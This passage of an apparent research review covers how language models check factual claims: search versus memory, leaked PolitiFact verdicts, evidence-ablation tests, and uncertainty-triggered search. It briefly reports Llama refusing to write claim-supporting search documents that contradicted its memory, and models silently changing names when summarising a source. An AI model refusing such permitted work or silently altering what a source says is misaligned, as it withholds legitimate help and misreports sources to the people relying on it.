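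|---|---|---|---|
| True claims, from memory | 86.7% | 2.4% | 10.9% |
| True claims, with search | 67.9% | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| False claims, from memory | 38.7% | 5.5% | 55.8% |
| False claims, with search | 71.6% | 12.8% | 15.6% |
| All claims, from memory | 50.1% | 4.7% | 45.2% |
| All claims, with search | 70.7% | 13.2% | 16.1% |

With search, GPT-4o gave 203 more verdicts than from memory, but 59 more were wrong. When it gave a verdict, it was right 84% of the time, down from 91% from memory. Search helped only with false claims. On true claims, GPT-4o gave fewer right verdicts than before, so some search results must have led it away from right answers it had given from memory. Rejecting every claim would have been right for 76% of all claims, more than GPT-4o got right with search.

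Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to bad reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing. The search found nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave verdicts on 74 of them, and 64 were correct. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model treated the lack of results as a sign that the claim was false. That assumption is usually right when three quarters of the claims are false, but it would lead a model to reject true claims about small local events.

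This was a basic form of search. Current systems can open pages, rewrite their queries and search again, so they should make fewer of these mistakes. But searching more won't necessarily reveal that a page is about the wrong person. The page can look relevant because it has the right name, and everything on it may be true of the person it describes.

In one documented case, Llama 2 13B wrote a biography from Wikipedia passages that merged two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and a man in American football. A checker that searches for "Dick Hanley died in 1970" could make a similar mistake if it finds only the swimmer's page and rejects a claim that is true of the other man. Adding a detail to the query, such as "swimmer", should help, just as "company Apple" helped models pick the right meaning of a name from memory.

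### Searches that find somebody else's verdict

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models checked 6,137 political claims from memory, with web search and with prepared evidence. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated each claim on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The 15 models tested came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and could also answer "Not Enough Information".

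The researchers scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 if the ratings were equally common. From memory, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models did not consistently do better, and where they did, the average gain was 0.06.

These scores understate how well the models judge claims, because rating a "Mostly true" claim "Half true" counts as entirely wrong. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false.

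Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. It lowered the scores of two Gemini 2.0 models, which almost never linked to a source and so may have made little use of the search. The researchers also summarised about 24,000 PolitiFact articles and gave the models the three, six or nine summaries that best matched each claim. This helped every model, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 with nine summaries.

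But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and a set of six included the article about the claim itself 98% of the time, so the models mainly had to find the right summary and copy its rating. A score of 0.90 shows that they can use an existing fact-check, which is useful when an old rumour returns, but not that they can weigh evidence about a new claim. The web search results have the same weakness, since the two GPT models linked to the original PolitiFact article in about 45% of their answers.

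Lu and Setiawan estimated how much such hindsight matters. They tried to date the web pages that AVeriTeC supplies as evidence, then gave Qwen3-14B either the pages from before each claim or all the pages, up to five at a time. The table shows its accuracy on 2,513 claims. In the second row, the model had no evidence for more than half of the claims, because the researchers found no page clearly older than the claim.

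| Evidence | All claims | Some earlier evidence | No earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | not given | not given |
| From before the claim | 78.2% | 82.4% | 74.6% |
| From any date | 84.4% | 85.5% | 83.5% |

Evidence from any date improved on memory by about nine points, but evidence from before the claim added only about three. The smaller figure probably understates what a fact-checker could have found at the time, because the researchers left out pages they couldn't date. The 3.1-point gain for claims with some earlier evidence is closer to the effect of hindsight alone, and the researchers treat it as an upper limit. Later evidence made no difference on a second dataset, QuanTemp++, but that dataset contains very little later evidence.

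All these results come from small models or models released in 2025 or earlier. Larger models recall more, and in INTRA's tests GPT-4.1 judged claims better from memory than three small models did with search. A current model should therefore do better on old claims, but its advantage on future news will depend on how well it searches.

### When memory outweighs the evidence

When a model is given evidence and judges a familiar claim correctly, it may have used the evidence or remembered the fact. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by removing the evidence.

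A model first reads a claim and a set of sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences that support it. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again, then repeat this for four rounds. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". The test uses two main measures:

- Immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after one round / accuracy before any deletion)
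- End-state retention = 1 − (accuracy after four rounds / accuracy before any deletion)

A high value on the second measure means that little accuracy remains, despite the measure's name. The next table shows the results on FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia, converted back into accuracy. Lower accuracy after deletion is better here, because it means the model stopped giving a verdict that the remaining text may no longer justify.

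| Model | All sentences | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on memory than on the evidence. This conclusion fits Llama better than Gemini, which almost stopped giving verdicts by the end. The first round is also hard to interpret, because the models had cited only about 65% to 70% of the sentences annotators marked as evidence. They may have kept their verdicts because they found another sentence that supported them. On scientific claims, even Llama lost 93% of its accuracy by the fourth round, perhaps because it remembered fewer of those facts.

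Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem much worse. After Llama trained on FEVER claims with their evidence, it kept 89% of its accuracy when the cited sentences disappeared. It had never seen an example in which the evidence was missing. The researchers' remedy, REAL, shows the model every training claim twice, once with the evidence and once without, and minimises

loss = −log *P*(right verdict and evidence | all sentences) − log *P*("not enough information" | sentences without the evidence)

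With this training, Llama was right on 95.7% of FEVER claims and kept less than 1% of that accuracy after the first deletion. But on climate claims, which it had not trained on, it was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training a model to rely less on its memory may make it abstain too readily when the evidence is scattered.

Checking a claim from memory isn't always worse than checking it against evidence. In *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026) tested two small GPT models on 300 claims based on DBpedia, a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities, such as a person and a city linked by the relation "birthplace". The models judged each claim from memory, then with all the links attached to the entities in it.

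| | From memory | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, claims with a replaced entity or value | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, claims that need several links | 73.0% | 73.0% |

The evidence prompt also included worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, so the links may not explain the whole gain. GPT-4.1-mini got 49 claims right only with the graph and 21 right only from memory. At least one of its two answers was right on 91% of the claims, seven percentage points more than with the graph alone. To get that benefit, a system would need a way to choose the right answer when the two disagree.

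The claims with a replaced entity most closely resemble the confusions in this report. GPT-4o-mini judged 87% of them correctly from memory and 80% with the graph, though this difference could be due to chance.

A model's memory can also change what it reports from a source. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones and asked models to summarise or rephrase the texts. One of their examples describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A faithful summary would keep that error, but a model may change "American" to "Chinese" without noting the change.

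GPT-4o changed about 5% of the altered names back to the true ones in its summaries, and GPT-4o-mini did so about half as often. These rates count names that the summaries left out, so the share is higher among the names that the models mentioned. GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the names in the first quarter of a text, but only 2.4% in the middle half and 1.0% in the last quarter. Telling the models to use only the given text roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

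When the task is to find errors in an article, a checker that summarises the article first may correct a false claim in the summary and then approve the claim. The study counted only changes from a false name to the true one, but a model with a wrong memory could presumably do the reverse. If it reads that Kennedy was born in Washington and restates this as Boston, the source will seem to support the wrong birthplace.

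Memory can also affect the search. In a second test of HerO, researchers had Llama 3.1 write short documents that supported a claim, refuted it or stayed neutral, then used these documents to guide the search. About half of the evidence found with each type of document was unique to that type, but the final verdicts changed little. Llama sometimes refused to write in support of a claim that conflicted with its stored knowledge.

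A more drastic solution is to keep a model from learning most names. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced most names in the training text with labels such as "PERSON184". They compared small models trained on this text with otherwise identical models trained on the original text. The new models could recall almost no facts about entities, but they used retrieved evidence better. On FEVER claims, a 1.7B model trained this way scored 89.4% F1 when the search had found the right passage, compared with 86.1% for the ordinary model. When the right passage was missing, the scores were 62.7% and 54.3%.

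The labels also replace names in both the question and the evidence, which could make the two easier to match and explain part of the gain. They wouldn't distinguish namesakes. The labels depend on the name as written, so both Dick Hanleys would probably get the same one.

### Deciding when to search

Searching for every claim is slow and can introduce new errors, so some systems search only when the model seems unsure. Suppose the model's memory gives the right verdict with probability *p*, and a search would raise this to *r*. If a wrong verdict costs *L* and a search costs *k*, searching is worthwhile when

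(*r* − *p*) × *L* > *k*

For example, if a wrong verdict is 100 times as bad as having to search and *r* is 84%, the system should search whenever *p* is below 83%. But it has to estimate *p* for each claim, and models often misjudge how reliable their answers are.

In January 2026, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, proposed a method that uses two signals. The first, certainty, comes from the probabilities that the model gives to a verdict of true or false:

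certainty = |*P*(true) − *P*(false)|

If the two most likely tokens both express the same verdict, such as "True" and "true", the method sets certainty to 1.

For the second signal, consistency, the model explains the claim several times on the assumption that it is true, and several times on the assumption that it is false. A separate small model compares every explanation from one group with every explanation from the other and estimates how likely they are to contradict each other:

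consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

Wang and colleagues give the example of the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that has learned the correct answer will name Canberra whichever assumption it is given, so its explanations agree. This requires the model to answer correctly despite a false assumption. A model that supports whatever it is told to assume would give contradictory explanations even about facts it has learned well.

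The system answers from memory only if both signals are above their cut-offs, and otherwise it searches. The table applies this rule to the false claim that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston. The numbers are invented, and both cut-offs are 0.7.

| What the model remembers | Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, firmly | 0.95 | 0.95 | Rejects the claim without searching |
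| Boston, firmly | 0.95 | 0.95 | Accepts the claim without searching |
| Boston, but Washington if told to assume the claim is false | 0.80 | 0.20 | Searches for the point on which the explanations disagree |
| Neither city, only that the family was from the East Coast | 0.10 | 0.90 | Works out what it needs to know, then searches |
| Both cities, about equally strongly | 0.10 | 0.20 | Searches repeatedly and reviews the evidence each time |

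The method did better than FIRE, an earlier system that searches when the model's stated confidence is low. The next table gives F1 scores for GPT-4o on scientific claims (SciFact), claims that language models wrote (FELM) and claims that combine four facts from Wikipedia (HoVER).

| | New method, true claims | FIRE, true claims | New method, false claims | FIRE, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
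| SciFact | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| FELM | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| HoVER | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

SciFact and HoVER had fewer than 200 claims each, so the smaller differences could be chance. The new method also searches more thoroughly than FIRE for the hardest claims, which could explain some of its lead. But it did better even when Wang and colleagues gave both systems the same search tool, so the signals seem to help.

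They also measured how far each kind of confidence was from the actual share of right verdicts. The combined signal was closer than the model's stated confidence in all 15 model-dataset pairs. Consistency alone was even closer in nine of them, so certainty may add less than the design suggests.

It is unclear how much the method saves. Wang and colleagues argue that it avoids unnecessary searches, but they don't report the number of searches or the cost, or compare it with a version that searches for every claim. To compute the signals with three explanations for each assumption, the system also has to produce six explanations and make 18 comparisons before it decides whether to search. For a simple claim, a single search might take less work.

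When the model confidently confuses Boston with Washington, the system misses the error because it can't distinguish the confusion from knowledge. Like tests that compare repeated answers, both signals measure only how settled the model's memory is. The method could still catch some semantic illusions, such as the one in the third row of the table. If assuming the claim is false leads the model to recall Washington, its explanations will disagree and the system will search.

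Stricter cut-offs would catch more of the doubtful cases, but to catch the high-confidence Boston error, the system would also have to run searches for high-confidence answers that were correct. It could instead search for a random sample of its high-confidence claims. That would find only some of the errors among them, but it would show how common those errors are.
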